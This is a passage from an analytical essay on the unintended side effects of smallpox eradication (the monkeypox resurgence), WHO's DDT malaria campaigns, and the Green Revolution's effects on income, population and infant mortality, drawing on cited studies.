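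People over 30, most of whom had a vaccination scar, still rarely caught the disease, while teenagers now caught it almost as often as small children. Across all nine zones, among people born before vaccination ended in 1980, there were 0.78 cases per 10,000 vaccinated people and 4.05 per 10,000 unvaccinated people. This 5.2-fold difference implies that the vaccine still prevented about 81% of cases at least 25 years after vaccination. The comparison was not randomized, but Fine and colleagues had estimated a similar 85% in the 1980s.

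But the loss of personal protection does not by itself explain a twentyfold rise. In 1981 about 85% of people in the region had a vaccination scar, and by the time of the new count about 25% did. If the vaccine prevents 85% of infections, average susceptibility rose from 28% to 79% of an unvaccinated person's, slightly less than a threefold increase. The rate also rose fourteenfold among children under five, even though many in that age group were already unvaccinated in the 1980s.

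Lost immunity may also have contributed indirectly to the remaining increase. Parents and older siblings who are no longer immune can pass the virus on, so each infection from an animal leads to more human cases. In Zaire in 1982–84, investigators attributed 144 cases to animals and 66 to other people, or about 1.5 cases for each infection from an animal, which corresponds to an R of about 0.3. The general formula is 1/(1 − R), which gives 2.5 cases when R is 0.6 and 10 when R is 0.9. Cases could therefore multiply even if the model was right that R would stay below 1. When R is near 1, a small error in its estimate greatly changes the expected number of cases, and Rimoin and colleagues note that the model included no statistical uncertainty.

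The model also could not account for changes in the animals that carry the virus, or in people's contact with them. Civil war and poverty had made villagers rely more on monkeys, squirrels and other rodents for meat. Loggers and farmers were clearing forest, which may have brought people closer to the squirrels that live in degraded woodland and oil palms. Rates were highest among boys and young men in forested zones, the likely hunters. Rimoin and colleagues could not divide the rise among these causes, partly because they lacked the money to follow up patients and trace who had infected whom.

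The researchers consider their estimate conservative because they had less money than WHO's teams, could not reach every patient and offered no reward. But they chose the district partly because most of the outbreaks reported since 1996 had occurred there, so the twentyfold rise in Kole may not hold for the whole country.

### From forest villages to a worldwide epidemic

In *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox*, Bunge, Hoet and colleagues (2022) traced the longer trend through 66 articles and reports. Several of the researchers work for Bavarian Nordic, which sells a vaccine against the disease. The team found 48 confirmed or probable cases in the 1970s and more than 500 in the 1990s. Congo then began to report mainly suspected cases, with nearly 19,000 in the 2010s. The typical patient's age rose from 4 to 21. In 2003 rodents imported from Ghana infected pet prairie dogs in the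 United States, and 47 people fell ill.

In 2022 monkeypox began to spread worldwide, mostly among men who have sex with men. By August there were more than 40,000 cases in nearly 100 countries. Weyer and Blumberg (2022), in *Monkeypox*, write that scientists had expected the end of smallpox vaccination to have an effect, but that the danger materialised "in a way that was not foreseen".

WHO has since counted 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths in 145 countries and territories between January 2022 and July 2026, according to a summary of its September report in Nairametrics' *WHO says Africa accounts for 75% of mpox cases* (2026). Africa had 52,424 confirmed cases and 238 deaths from January 2025 to mid-August 2026, according to figures from the same report in allAfrica (2026). The largest current outbreak is in Madagascar. These totals are too low, because many patients are never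 tested. In *Mpox* (2026), its situation report on the weeks to mid-June, WHO recorded only eight confirmed cases in Congo over six weeks and warned that the country's health services were busy with Ebola and were reporting late.

Simpson, Heymann and colleagues (2020), in *Human monkeypox*, estimated that more than 70% of the world's people were no longer protected against smallpox and related viruses, and they called the return of monkeypox an unintended consequence of eradication. The epidemic would presumably have been much smaller if most adults had still been immune. But the disease has spread unevenly, even though people lack immunity almost everywhere. WHO finds that it passes mainly through sex, then within households and local communities. R can be below 1 in a whole population and well above 1 in a network of people who have many sexual partners. The data for the 1980s model came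 from forest villages, most with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, and included no such network.

Lost immunity therefore helps explain why a large mpox epidemic was possible, but sexual networks better explain where it happened. HIV explains much about who dies. Of the 114 people in the Americas who died of mpox and whose HIV status was known, 111 had HIV, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas* (2026).

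It is harder to say how much changes in the mpox virus have contributed to its spread. Virologists divide the virus into branches called clades, and clade IIb caused the 2022 epidemic. Sakshi Post's *Mpox spreading to more countries, 17 deaths in Africa* (2025) reports that WHO has since found clade Ib circulating among men who have sex with men. The news site Lebanon24 describes two travellers infected with a mixture of the two clades, but WHO considers two cases too few to judge how that mixture spreads. These reports are evidence that the virus is changing, but not that genetic change, rather than a new route of transmission, made it spread faster.

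By the standard of dated documents, people foresaw the increase in monkeypox. They did not foresee that the virus would persist among people, and the best study of the 1980s had predicted the opposite. I would class the loss of protection as a response effect. Health ministries stopped vaccinating because smallpox was gone, and they could have continued in the forest villages. (The polio campaign faced a similar problem when it withdrew part of its vaccine in 2016.)

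### Other side effects

The campaign's method, vaccination, caused complications that doctors had known about long before 1967. In the United States, about one person in a million died after a first vaccination. Vaccination continued to cause some harm after the campaign. Several armies kept vaccinating recruits, who sometimes infected people at home with the vaccine virus. Some American doctors also caused severe complications by using the vaccine as a doubtful treatment for herpes.

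Monkeypox killed about one in nine unvaccinated patients in Zaire, so the 331 cases found there in five years would mean roughly 35 deaths. Vaccinating the region's young children would probably have killed fewer people, unless the vaccine was far more dangerous there than in America. The expense of vaccinating so many people against a rare disease therefore seems a better reason for the decision to end vaccination there than the vaccine's danger.

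The 1978 laboratory outbreak occurred at the University of Birmingham in England, where virologists were experimenting with smallpox virus. It killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Experts had good reason to foresee such an accident, since a London laboratory had caused an outbreak in 1973 and WHO had been trying since 1976 to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the virus. The outbreak was at least partly a side effect of the means used to eradicate smallpox, because Birmingham scientists belonged to a group that WHO had convened to investigate, among other things, whether animals harbored smallpox, and this research required the virus.

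After the Birmingham outbreak, laboratories gave up their stocks more readily. The virus was held by 75 laboratories in 1975, and from 1984 by only two, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. In 1986 the same committee that had dismissed monkeypox recommended destroying the remaining stocks, but governments repeatedly postponed this, and the United States and Russia have kept theirs. WHO had never required every sample to be destroyed as a condition of eradication, because nobody could search every freezer in the world.

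The stocks of smallpox virus became more dangerous as immunity faded. This is an effect of success, because any method of ending smallpox would eventually have left people without immunity to it. Rimoin and colleagues list monkeypox and vulnerability to a deliberate release as the two major harms that followed eradication. An attack would be a response effect, because someone would have to exploit that vulnerability.

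The Commission foresaw part of this danger. It thought the virus very unlikely to return from laboratories or animals, but advised WHO to keep vaccine for 200 million people in case of "unforeseen circumstances". The passage does not mention an attack. WHO soon had enough for about 300 million people, which cost $24,000 a year to store and test, but the committee decided in 1986 that the reserve was no longer necessary. Rich countries later built their own stocks, and in August 2026 international agencies launched a separate stockpile of vaccine for mpox outbreaks.

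The campaign also used force. The historian Paul Greenough, writing in 1995 about its last years in India and Bangladesh, described how vaccinators intimidated people who refused vaccination and sometimes held them down. This was an effect of the means, and the vaccinators knew they were coercing people. Greenough also worried that resentment could make people resist the next vaccination campaign. That would be a response effect, and it is much harder to measure than a death from the vaccine.

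### Weighing mpox against smallpox

Mpox has killed far fewer people since 1980 than smallpox did before eradication. WHO's count of 529 confirmed mpox deaths since 2022 is too low and leaves out earlier decades. Bunge and colleagues found 28,815 suspected cases in Congo between 2000 and 2019. If all of them were real and 10.6% of the patients died, their estimated rate for the Central African clade, that adds about 3,000 deaths. Even if the true total since 1980 were 20,000, several times what these records suggest, and the end of vaccination had caused all of it, that would be about 430 deaths a year, compared with some 2 million from smallpox in 1967.

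Even without eradication, ordinary vaccination would have kept reducing smallpox, so we can't estimate the deaths eradication prevented by multiplying 2 million by the years since then. But vaccination would have had to prevent more than 99.9% of the deaths to do as well as eradication, and it would have continued to cause complications.

Everyone is free of smallpox, but mpox mainly harms Africans in places with poor health services, men who have sex with men, and people with HIV. Rimoin and colleagues complained in 2010 that rich countries had prepared for a smallpox attack, but no country had taken responsibility for monkeypox in rural Africa. Whether large gains for most people can justify such losses for a few is a moral question, but nobody had to make that choice here, because WHO could have ended smallpox and still monitored monkeypox.

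A single case cannot tell us how often successful interventions have serious side effects, and smallpox may well be an unusually favourable one, because the virus infected only people and the campaign's leaders kept good records. The documents do show that a correct warning was not enough. The Commission predicted the right effect and asked for the right precaution, but it tied the main review to a fixed date, 1985, when many adults were still immune. A review tied to the level of immunity would have kept WHO monitoring until immunity had fallen far enough to test its forecast.

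## Field and epidemiological evidence from the DDT campaigns

Malaria was a harder target than smallpox. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person. Infected people may have no symptoms, and one common species, *Plasmodium vivax*, can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse long afterwards. No vaccine existed in the 1950s, so WHO relied mainly on spraying DDT inside homes.

### How spraying a wall can end malaria

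After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite has to develop inside the mosquito for about ten days in a warm climate before the mosquito can pass it on. The mosquito feeds every two or three days during that time, and many species rest on a nearby wall after each meal. If health workers have sprayed the walls with DDT, the mosquito has to survive several doses before it can infect anyone.

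The British malariologist George Macdonald showed mathematically how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of mosquitoes survive from one day to the next. The share that survives ten days is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If spraying lowers daily survival to 60%, the share falls to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. These survivors also live only about two more days on average, instead of nine and a half. Together, these changes reduce the time that mosquitoes spend able to infect people by a factor of about 280. A campaign can therefore bring R, the number of people the average patient infects, below 1 even if many mosquitoes remain alive.

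*Program to Eradicate Malaria in Sardinia, 1946–1950* (Tognotti, 2009) describes a campaign to exterminate the island's malaria mosquito. The mosquito survived, but malaria disappeared. Once the parasite has died out in people, mosquitoes can return without bringing the disease back, as long as no infected traveller reintroduces it.

The method requires walls to spray, but many houses in parts of Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, had few or none. Residents also often refused to let sprayers in. Cheng (1968), in *Responses of Anopheles balabacensis to various patterns of DDT-spraying of shelters*, blamed these conditions for the persistence of malaria there.

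### A deadline set by resistance

WHO's member states made malaria eradication their goal in 1955, and both the hope of achieving it and the deadline came from experience in Greece. In some Greek districts, a few years of spraying had stopped transmission almost completely, which suggested that health workers could then stop spraying permanently. Elsewhere in Greece, the mosquito *Anopheles sacharovi* reappeared shortly after spraying, and laboratory tests confirmed that it had become resistant to DDT. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) explains that malariologists took this as a warning that DDT would work only for a limited time. They judged that five years would be enough to interrupt transmission, and that the risk of resistance would grow with longer spraying.

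WHO's expert committee on malaria designed a plan with four phases:

1. Preparation. The country sets up a national eradication service.
2. Attack. Workers spray every house in the malarious areas. By the fourth year, surveys should find no infected infants and fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year.
3. Consolidation. Spraying stops, and staff look for the remaining cases and treat them before they can spread. This phase ends after three years without a locally acquired case.
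4. Maintenance. The ordinary health service takes over and stays on guard until malaria has gone from the whole world.

Planners had therefore foreseen resistance and treated it as a reason to attack malaria quickly. This seems sensible, because merely suppressing the disease would have required decades of spraying, which would have killed the susceptible mosquitoes and left the resistant ones to breed. But the plan was also risky. A country that stopped before eliminating the parasite might have to fight malaria again with a less effective insecticide, at a time when many of its children had never acquired any immunity.

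Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in many countries, and farmers sped this up by spraying it on fields where mosquitoes bred. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes the effects of resistance as quite varied. In Nicaragua the programme failed in 1960, when mosquitoes had become resistant to both DDT and dieldrin, another insecticide, and money was short. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so replacing it made the shortage worse. In India resistance was widespread, but DDT still worked to some extent and other insecticides were effective.

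WHO's programme ended in 1969 with malaria still common in much of the tropics. According to *Sixth Africa malaria day in 2006*, mainland sub-Saharan Africa was never part of it, probably because the local mosquitoes spread malaria so efficiently and the cost would have been so high. Some programmes elsewhere had lasting success. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria from their territory, most of them during the WHO campaign.

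### Sri Lanka's seventeen cases

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a promising place for the plan. It is an island with one main malaria mosquito, which usually rests indoors after feeding, and the postal service could deliver blood samples to the central laboratory within a day. Workers had been spraying DDT since 1945. When the country began its eradication programme in 1958, it skipped the preparatory phase because it already had the staff and facilities. By 1963 it was down to 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad.

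The following figures come from *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*, by Cohen and colleagues, and WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017). The 1946 figure probably includes many fevers that were not confirmed as malaria in a laboratory.

| Year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million |
| 1953 | 91,990 |
| 1963 | 17 |
| 1964 | 150 |
| 1969 | 538,000 |
| 1975 | 390,943 |
| 1987 | 687,599 |
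| 1999 | 264,549 |
| 2005 | 1,640 |
| 2012 | 23 (locally acquired) |
| 2013 | 0 (locally acquired) |

Officials stopped almost all spraying in April 1963, according to Karunaweera and colleagues, although other accounts give 1964. New cases appeared within months, and workers resumed spraying in the affected areas, but cases kept increasing. Between July and September 1967 there were 800 reported cases, mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. The infection then spread across the island, partly through crowds who came from elsewhere to a gem-mining centre and a religious centre. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* gives estimates of 500,000 to 1.5 million cases for the whole epidemic, but only 58 reported deaths. Nearly all the infections were *P. vivax*, which is much less deadly than the other main species. An epidemic in 1934–35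 had killed about 80,000 people.

WHO lists several causes of the epidemic: officials stopped spraying too early, searchers missed cases in the jungle, people were moving around the country, the weather was abnormal, and domestic and foreign money ran short. Doctors had also cut the course of primaquine, the drug that prevents relapses, from 14 days to 5, which probably added to the later peaks. Scientists first found DDT resistance in Sri Lanka in 1969, when the epidemic had already covered most of the island. Mosquitoes may have been resistant earlier, but this is now impossible to check because, as Karunaweera and colleagues note, nobody kept specimens.

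Resistance probably did not start the epidemic, though the fear of it may have contributed. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* lists preventing resistance as a reason for stopping the spraying. Most accounts emphasise the low number of cases, which was the plan's signal to stop. Officials had also had a warning in Sri Lanka itself, where they reduced spraying in 1954 because cases were falling and had to restore it quickly when cases rose.

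Officials in Sri Lanka stopped spraying DDT to follow WHO's plan, so environmentalism is a poor explanation for malaria's return there. The United States did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972. Some advocates of DDT blame environmentalists for malaria's return, which may be right in some places. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned many Americans against pesticides, and *Discover* describes critics of Carson who argue that reduced use of DDT led to a dramatic rise in malaria in Africa and South America.

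The country went back to ordinary control. It switched to the insecticide malathion in 1977 and, after mosquitoes had become resistant to that too, to a third type, the pyrethroids, in 1994. Local transmission ended in 2012, almost half a century after the year of the 17 cases.

### Seventy-five resurgences

Sri Lanka was one of many countries where malaria came back after a successful campaign. To find every documented case, Cohen and colleagues searched medical databases for reports of malaria "resurging" or "re-emerging", screened 927 records and identified 208 relevant reports. They counted a resurgence when control measures had previously reduced malaria in an area and it then rose for more than one year or season. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s.

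They then recorded every cause that anyone had suggested. Most events had more than one:

- Writers attributed 68 of the 75 events (91%) at least partly to a weakened control programme. The most common reason for the weakening was a shortage of money, which Cohen and colleagues count in 39 events in their abstract and 37 in their main text.
- In 44 events (59%), they thought that conditions had become better for malaria, for example because infected people had moved in or new irrigation had given mosquitoes more places to breed.
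- Only 24 events (32%) involved resistance to insecticides or drugs or another technical problem.

India had an estimated 100 million malaria cases a year in the early twentieth century and about 100,000 in 1965. The American government had been supplying the DDT. When it stopped, India could not make or buy enough, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of WHO-supported spraying cut the share of people infected to 2% or less. In 1957 WHO passed the cost to the local government. The cost equalled the district's entire health budget, so the spraying ended and malaria returned.

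The evidence for these attributions is thin, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed argument or analysis. Weakened programmes account for 27 of those 45 and technical problems for three, so the ranking is the same if we count only the better-supported causes. But the categories overlap. If resistance means that a ministry needs a more expensive insecticide and it can't afford one, someone will record the cause as a shortage of money.

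A bigger limitation is that the review includes only programmes in which malaria came back. It explains why that happened, but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Of the 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, Cohen and colleagues found only four with a later resurgence, which suggests that elimination usually lasts. Sri Lanka had not quite eliminated malaria, with six locally acquired cases in 1963.

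Not every resurgence was a side effect of the campaign before it. In Ethiopia, donors withdrew after a military coup, and in Tajikistan a war disrupted control. But in several places donors seem to have left because malaria had declined. Thailand lost its foreign assistance in 1970, the year after the share of blood samples with malaria parasites had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later the share was 8%. Swaziland (now Eswatini) cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven when the disease no longer looked like a public health problem. These are response effects, like the end of vaccination against smallpox. Cohen and colleagues describe them as an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which a programme's success makes the disease less visible and so makes funding harder to sustain.

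Sabah may have a closer parallel to monkeypox. *Increasing Incidence of Plasmodium knowlesi Malaria* reports growing numbers of infections there with *Plasmodium knowlesi*, a malaria parasite of monkeys, following the control of the two main human malaria parasites. People may have lost some immunity that also protected them against the monkey parasite. But the cause is uncertain, because loggers and planters cleared much of the forest over the same decades and doctors can now identify the parasite more reliably.

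### Cats, caterpillars and eggshells

The best-known story about DDT's side effects is set in Borneo. In its popular form, WHO sprayed villages with DDT, which killed the wasps that preyed on thatch-eating caterpillars, so the villagers' roofs fell in. Geckos ate the poisoned insects, cats ate the geckos and died, and rats multiplied until they threatened to spread typhus and plague. WHO then parachuted 14,000 cats onto the island.

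Parts of this story are true. The blog RattleBag and Rhubarb obtained the Royal Air Force's operations record for 13 March 1960, which lists a drop of over 20 cats and other supplies at Bario, in the highlands of Sarawak. The cats were sent to fight rats that were threatening crops. Gempak, a popular website, quotes a 1959 WHO field report as saying that malaria spraying had "accidentally killed many cats" and made the rat problem worse. The quotation is second-hand, but it is consistent with the RAF record. The figure of 14,000 cats appears to be invented.

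It is less clear what killed the cats. According to Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop*, the sprayers treated longhouses with DDT, another insecticide called BHC, or both. Cats lick their fur, so they could have swallowed insecticide picked up from treated floors and bedding, without eating any geckos.

The caterpillar damage was also real, but it happened in North Borneo (now Sabah), then a separate colony from Sarawak. Cheng described it in a two-page report, *Deterioration of thatch roofs by moth larvae after house spraying* (1963). Somebody later joined the two episodes into a single chain of disasters. In *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs* (2008), O'Shaughnessy writes that the cat story influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying, so the embellishment may have affected policy.

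The evidence on birds is much stronger, but most of it concerns DDT sprayed on farms and forests rather than in houses. Birds of prey accumulate DDT and its breakdown product DDE from the animals they eat, and then lay eggs with shells so thin that the parents crush them. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs in old and new collections and found that peregrine falcons' shells had become nearly a fifth lighter for their size since the late 1940s, when DDT came into use. Researchers then fed DDE to captive kestrels and found that they laid eggs with thin shells, which makes other explanations unlikely.

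Farmers and foresters released far more DDT outdoors than a village sprayer could. According to American Heritage, in May 1945 American government scientists sprayed a 1,200-acre oak forest against moths at five pounds an acre. That is about 2.7 tonnes of DDT. At a typical dose of 2 grams per square metre, the same amount would cover the walls of nearly 7,000 houses with 200 square metres of wall each. Some DDT does escape from houses into soil and water, but the collapse of peregrines in Britain was a side effect of agriculture, and it would be a mistake to charge it to malaria control. (Farmers who grew the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution used pesticides too.)

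Scientific journals and general magazines reported the forest experiment, and it disturbed Carson, who then worked for the US government's wildlife service. *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* records that when DDT was new, many leaders of mosquito control also warned against relying on it too much. People therefore had reasons to expect harm from outdoor spraying before the malaria campaigns reached their height. I have found no sign that anyone predicted thin eggshells specifically.

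### Harm to people

Sprayers and people who live in sprayed houses absorb a lot of DDT, and its effects on their health are disputed. Tren and Roberts (2010), in *DDT and Malaria Prevention*, argue that in seven decades no properly replicated study has found a specific harm to human health, and that we should ignore such concerns until one does. Tren worked for Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigned for DDT. Bouwman, van den Berg and Kylin (2011), in a paper also titled *DDT and Malaria Prevention*, agree that DDT has saved many lives but consider it untenable to call house spraying safe without qualification. In a later reply, *DDT Paradox* (2011), they note that 12 of the 22 epidemiological studies from 2009 they had cited linked DDT to some medical condition.

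A count like this is weak evidence, because researchers can test many conditions in one study and some will show a link by chance. Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, are more informative. In California, Barbara Cohn and colleagues have followed the families of women who gave blood while pregnant between 1959 and 1967. In 2015 they reported that daughters whose mothers had the most of one form of DDT in their blood had nearly four times the odds of breast cancer by age 52 as those whose mothers had the least. In 2021 the team linked grandmothers' DDT levels to obesity and early first periods in granddaughters. WHO's cancer agency classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015.

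These Californians got DDT mostly from food and their surroundings, not from houses sprayed against malaria. American farmers used it heavily at the time, and people were often exposed to other chemicals too. A cohort in Limpopo, South Africa, where workers still spray houses, is more comparable to the malaria campaigns. Brenda Eskenazi and colleagues reported in 2018 that DDT in mothers' blood was not clearly related to their children's development at the ages of one and two. Exposure to pyrethroids, a common substitute, was associated with slightly lower scores on some tests. But those children are far too young for the study to show effects on cancer, and a village without spraying might have had more malaria, which also harms babies in the womb.

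The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants in force since 2004, bans DDT in agriculture but lets countries use it against insects that spread disease. The convention's members regularly review this exemption, which Corin and Weaver (2005) call controversial in *A risk analysis model with an ecological perspective on DDT*. In a report that Bouwman and colleagues quote, the treaty's expert group found that some places will still need DDT until affordable local alternatives are available.

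### More people, but richer people?

The DDT campaigns also saved lives, but it is hard to say how many. Sri Lanka's death rate fell sharply after 1945, but the country also had other improvements in health at the time. Langford, a demographer, reviews competing estimates of how much spraying contributed. Coale and Hoover (1958) credited it with "something less than half" of the decline up to 1950–52. Newman put its share at 42% over a somewhat longer period, which Meegama thought was too high.

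Saving lives could make a country richer or poorer. Healthier people can work and learn better, but a larger population has to share the same land and, at first, the same roads and machines. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tried to find out which effect was larger. They combined each country's death rates from 15 infectious diseases around 1940 with the dates when measures against them, such as penicillin and DDT, became available worldwide. A country with a lot of malaria had more to gain from DDT, so they could predict its gain in life expectancy without using data on its later economic performance.

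Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased the population by 1.7–2%, while total income rose much less. A 10% rise would therefore mean 17–20% more people, with no measurable gain in income per person.

David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink objected in 2014 that countries with poor health in 1940 may have grown more slowly afterwards because of it. Once they allowed for this, Acemoglu and Johnson's result no longer held. Acemoglu and Johnson replied with data going back to 1900 and still found no positive effect on income per person. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the countries with the worst health in 1940 nearly always gained the most, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of poor initial health from the effect of the improvement.

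Other economists avoid this problem by treating the campaigns as natural experiments and comparing regions within a country. Spraying made the biggest difference where malaria had been worst, so they check whether the gap between people born after the campaign and older people grew more in those regions than in less malarial ones. Hoyt Bleakley (2010) used this method in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and found that growing up without malaria raised adult incomes. Adrienne Lucas (2010) found that women in Sri Lanka and Paraguay got more schooling. In India, David Cutler and colleagues (2010) found modestly higher household spending among men, but no gain in men's education and mixed results for women's education.

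These findings don't contradict Acemoglu and Johnson as directly as they seem to. If a larger population lowers wages throughout a country, the effect won't show up in a comparison between regions, because wages fall in both kinds of region. Lucas later found that the end of malaria in Sri Lanka also raised the number of births, which she suggested could delay the gain in national income per person. I find this plausible, because individuals can benefit from a childhood without malaria while the country takes a generation to absorb the additional people. Even if average income never rose, people would still have had longer lives at about the same standard of living.

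### Which effects were foreseen

| Side effect | Type | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes resistant to DDT | Response | Yes, and it set the timetable |
| Money and staff withdrawn after success | Response | Partly; WHO's plan required continued vigilance |
| Dead cats and damaged thatch | Means | No known warning |
| DDT in people's bodies | Means | Early warnings about DDT, but not about specific long-term diseases |
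| Larger population | Success | Yes; economists were projecting its costs by 1958 |

The table omits thin eggshells because they were mainly a side effect of using DDT in farming and forestry.

Planners foresaw mosquito resistance and malaria resurgence to different degrees, but the precautions against them conflicted. Stopping spraying after a few years gave mosquitoes less time to become resistant, but left people unprotected if a few cases remained in the jungle. WHO planned to stop early and rely on surveillance to make that safe. Sri Lanka's surveillance was too weak, and by 1969 the country had both an epidemic and resistant mosquitoes.

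## Statistical studies of the Green Revolution

The Green Revolution raised harvests gradually, over decades in which medicine, trade and schooling also improved in many poor countries, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of what the new crops did. Economists have used natural experiments like those on malaria, comparing crops and places that benefited early with others that benefited late.

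### Short plants and what came with them

Fertiliser was once of limited use on wheat because the tall, traditional varieties grew heavy ears and fell over when well fed. In the 1950s the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico crossed their wheats with an extremely short Japanese variety called Norin 10. The offspring stayed upright and put more of their energy into grain and less into straw. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) estimated that a kilogram of nitrogen produced about 10 extra kilograms of grain with the old varieties and 20 to 25 with the new ones. The short rice from the Philippines worked on the same principle.

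The seeds needed fertiliser, reliable water and often pesticides to do well, and governments provided credit and guaranteed a price for the grain. Timing also became important, and a farmer who did everything at the right moment could harvest five tonnes of wheat in winter and seven of rice in summer from a hectare that used to yield two and a half tonnes a year in total.

### The breeders' timetable as a natural experiment

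Farmers who adopt a new variety early often have better land and more money than their neighbours. If researchers simply compared the two groups, they would credit the seeds with advantages the farmers already had. They can avoid this by using differences in when breeders released each crop's new varieties, which had nothing to do with individual farmers. International research centres released their first high-yielding wheat in 1965 and rice and maize in 1966, but millet only in 1982, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Wheat, rice and maize came first mainly because scientists in rich countries had already worked on them for decades. A country that grew rice therefore benefited almost 20 years before one that grew cassava.

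In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) used this timetable to study 90 developing countries in two steps. First, they compared different crops in the same country and year. A war or a new road affects millet as well as wheat, so the effects of such events largely cancel out. A crop's yields followed the same trend as those of other crops until its new varieties were released. Ten years after the release, its yields had risen 9% relative to those of other crops, and after 40 years they had risen 75%.

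In the second step, they calculated how much each country stood to gain from the new varieties, given the mix of crops it grew in the early 1960s. Their estimates imply that the new varieties raised yields by about 1.3% a year for cereals and 0.9% for root crops. If two countries grew only rice and cassava, for example, then by 2010 the rice would have had 44 years of improvement and yield 77% more, while the cassava would have had 26 years and yield 26% more. The predicted gain would be 67% for a country that started with 80% rice and 37% for one that started with 80% cassava. The researchers then tested whether countries with larger predicted gains also had faster growth in income, slower growth in population and so on.

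This comparison is valid only if the rice and wheat countries would otherwise have developed like the cassava and millet countries. Before 1965 the two groups' incomes grew at statistically indistinguishable rates, which supports this assumption, but they could still have diverged later for another reason. Many of the countries that gained early are in Asia and many that gained late are in Africa, and Asian industry boomed in these decades for reasons that may have had little to do with seeds. In the study's favour, the effect on income appears for wheat, rice and maize separately. The centres also gave their seeds away and farmers shared them, so a country could get them without an especially capable government.

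### Income and population

Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% by 2010, not counting any gain from moving land and labour to better uses. They estimate that income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had started ten years later. Part of the income gain came from people leaving farms for more productive work.

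Gollin and colleagues found that the Green Revolution slowed population growth, which is surprising because the end of malaria seems to have left countries with more people. Fewer infants and adults died where yields rose, but births fell by even more. A ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010. Gollin and colleagues suggest that as parents became richer, they chose to have fewer children and to educate them better. The smaller share of children in the population accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income per person.

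This result is less secure than the one on yields. Before the new seeds arrived, population was already growing faster in countries that grew a lot of wheat, rice and maize than in others, so the researchers had to adjust for a difference that the method assumes does not exist. The effect is also strongest in rice-growing countries, and several of these, including China and Indonesia, campaigned for smaller families in the same period. Even if the true effect were zero, the Green Revolution's success would not have produced the larger population that many people expected.

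Economists also disagree about the effect on income. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar et al., 2020) reports that Jacob Moscona, using a similar design, found no evidence that the new varieties raised national income, and found that they stimulated farming but shrank manufacturing. Gollin and colleagues' economic model suggests how the second finding could be compatible with their own. When yields rise, a district that can sell its grain elsewhere has a reason to specialise in farming, whereas a country that consumes most of what it grows needs fewer farmers. The model doesn't explain the disagreement about national income, which remains unresolved.

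Estimates of what would have happened without any Green Revolution are much less certain. Gollin and colleagues calculate that income per person in 2010 would have been about half its actual level, but they call that scenario somewhat implausible because other breeders would probably have produced similar seeds eventually. Farmers could also have grown more food with the old seeds. A critique in The India Forum (2023) blames India's wheat imports in the 1960s on policy rather than overpopulation. The government favoured heavy industry, accepted surplus American grain as cheap food for urban workers and urged farmers to grow crops for export, so they switched millions of acres from rice to jute. If this is right, a change of policy alone would have produced part of the later increase in harvests.

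### Infant deaths

von der Goltz and colleagues studied about 600,000 children born in rural areas of 37 countries between 1961 and 2000. They had no records of who planted which seeds in each village, so they predicted it from crop maps. Suppose wheat covers 60% of the cropland around a village and sorghum 40%. If half of the country's wheat and a tenth of its sorghum are modern varieties, the prediction for the village is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The team then checked whether infant deaths fell faster in places where this figure rose faster, after removing the trend of the country as a whole.

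Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s. The researchers attribute 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points of this fall, between a quarter and a half, to the new varieties. The effect was larger for boys and in poorer households, and it remained when they compared only siblings. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* converts the estimate into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year by the end of the period. That figure is consistent with roughly 115 million births a year in developing countries, but only if cities and countries outside the sample benefited as much as the villages in it.

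Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018) note that between 1960 and 2000 India's infant mortality fell from 163.8 to 66.6 per 1,000 births while its wheat yields rose from 0.86 to 2.79 tonnes per hectare. These trends alone are weak evidence that higher yields reduced infant mortality, since many other things improved over those 40 years. In the published version, written with Prashant Bharadwaj, they compared districts and found an effect about as large as the one in the 37 countries.

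The newest study, *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses records of 65,362 rural births in China between 1954 and 1987. In counties whose land was one standard deviation more suitable for wheat and maize, progress in breeding was associated with a fall in infant mortality of about 0.14 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.3 points that von der Goltz and colleagues found for a standard deviation, because it is based on differences in land suitability, while theirs is based on differences in how much of the land had modern varieties. The Chinese result therefore supports the finding that modern varieties reduced infant mortality, but it provides little evidence about the total size of the effect.

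### Did higher yields spare farmland?

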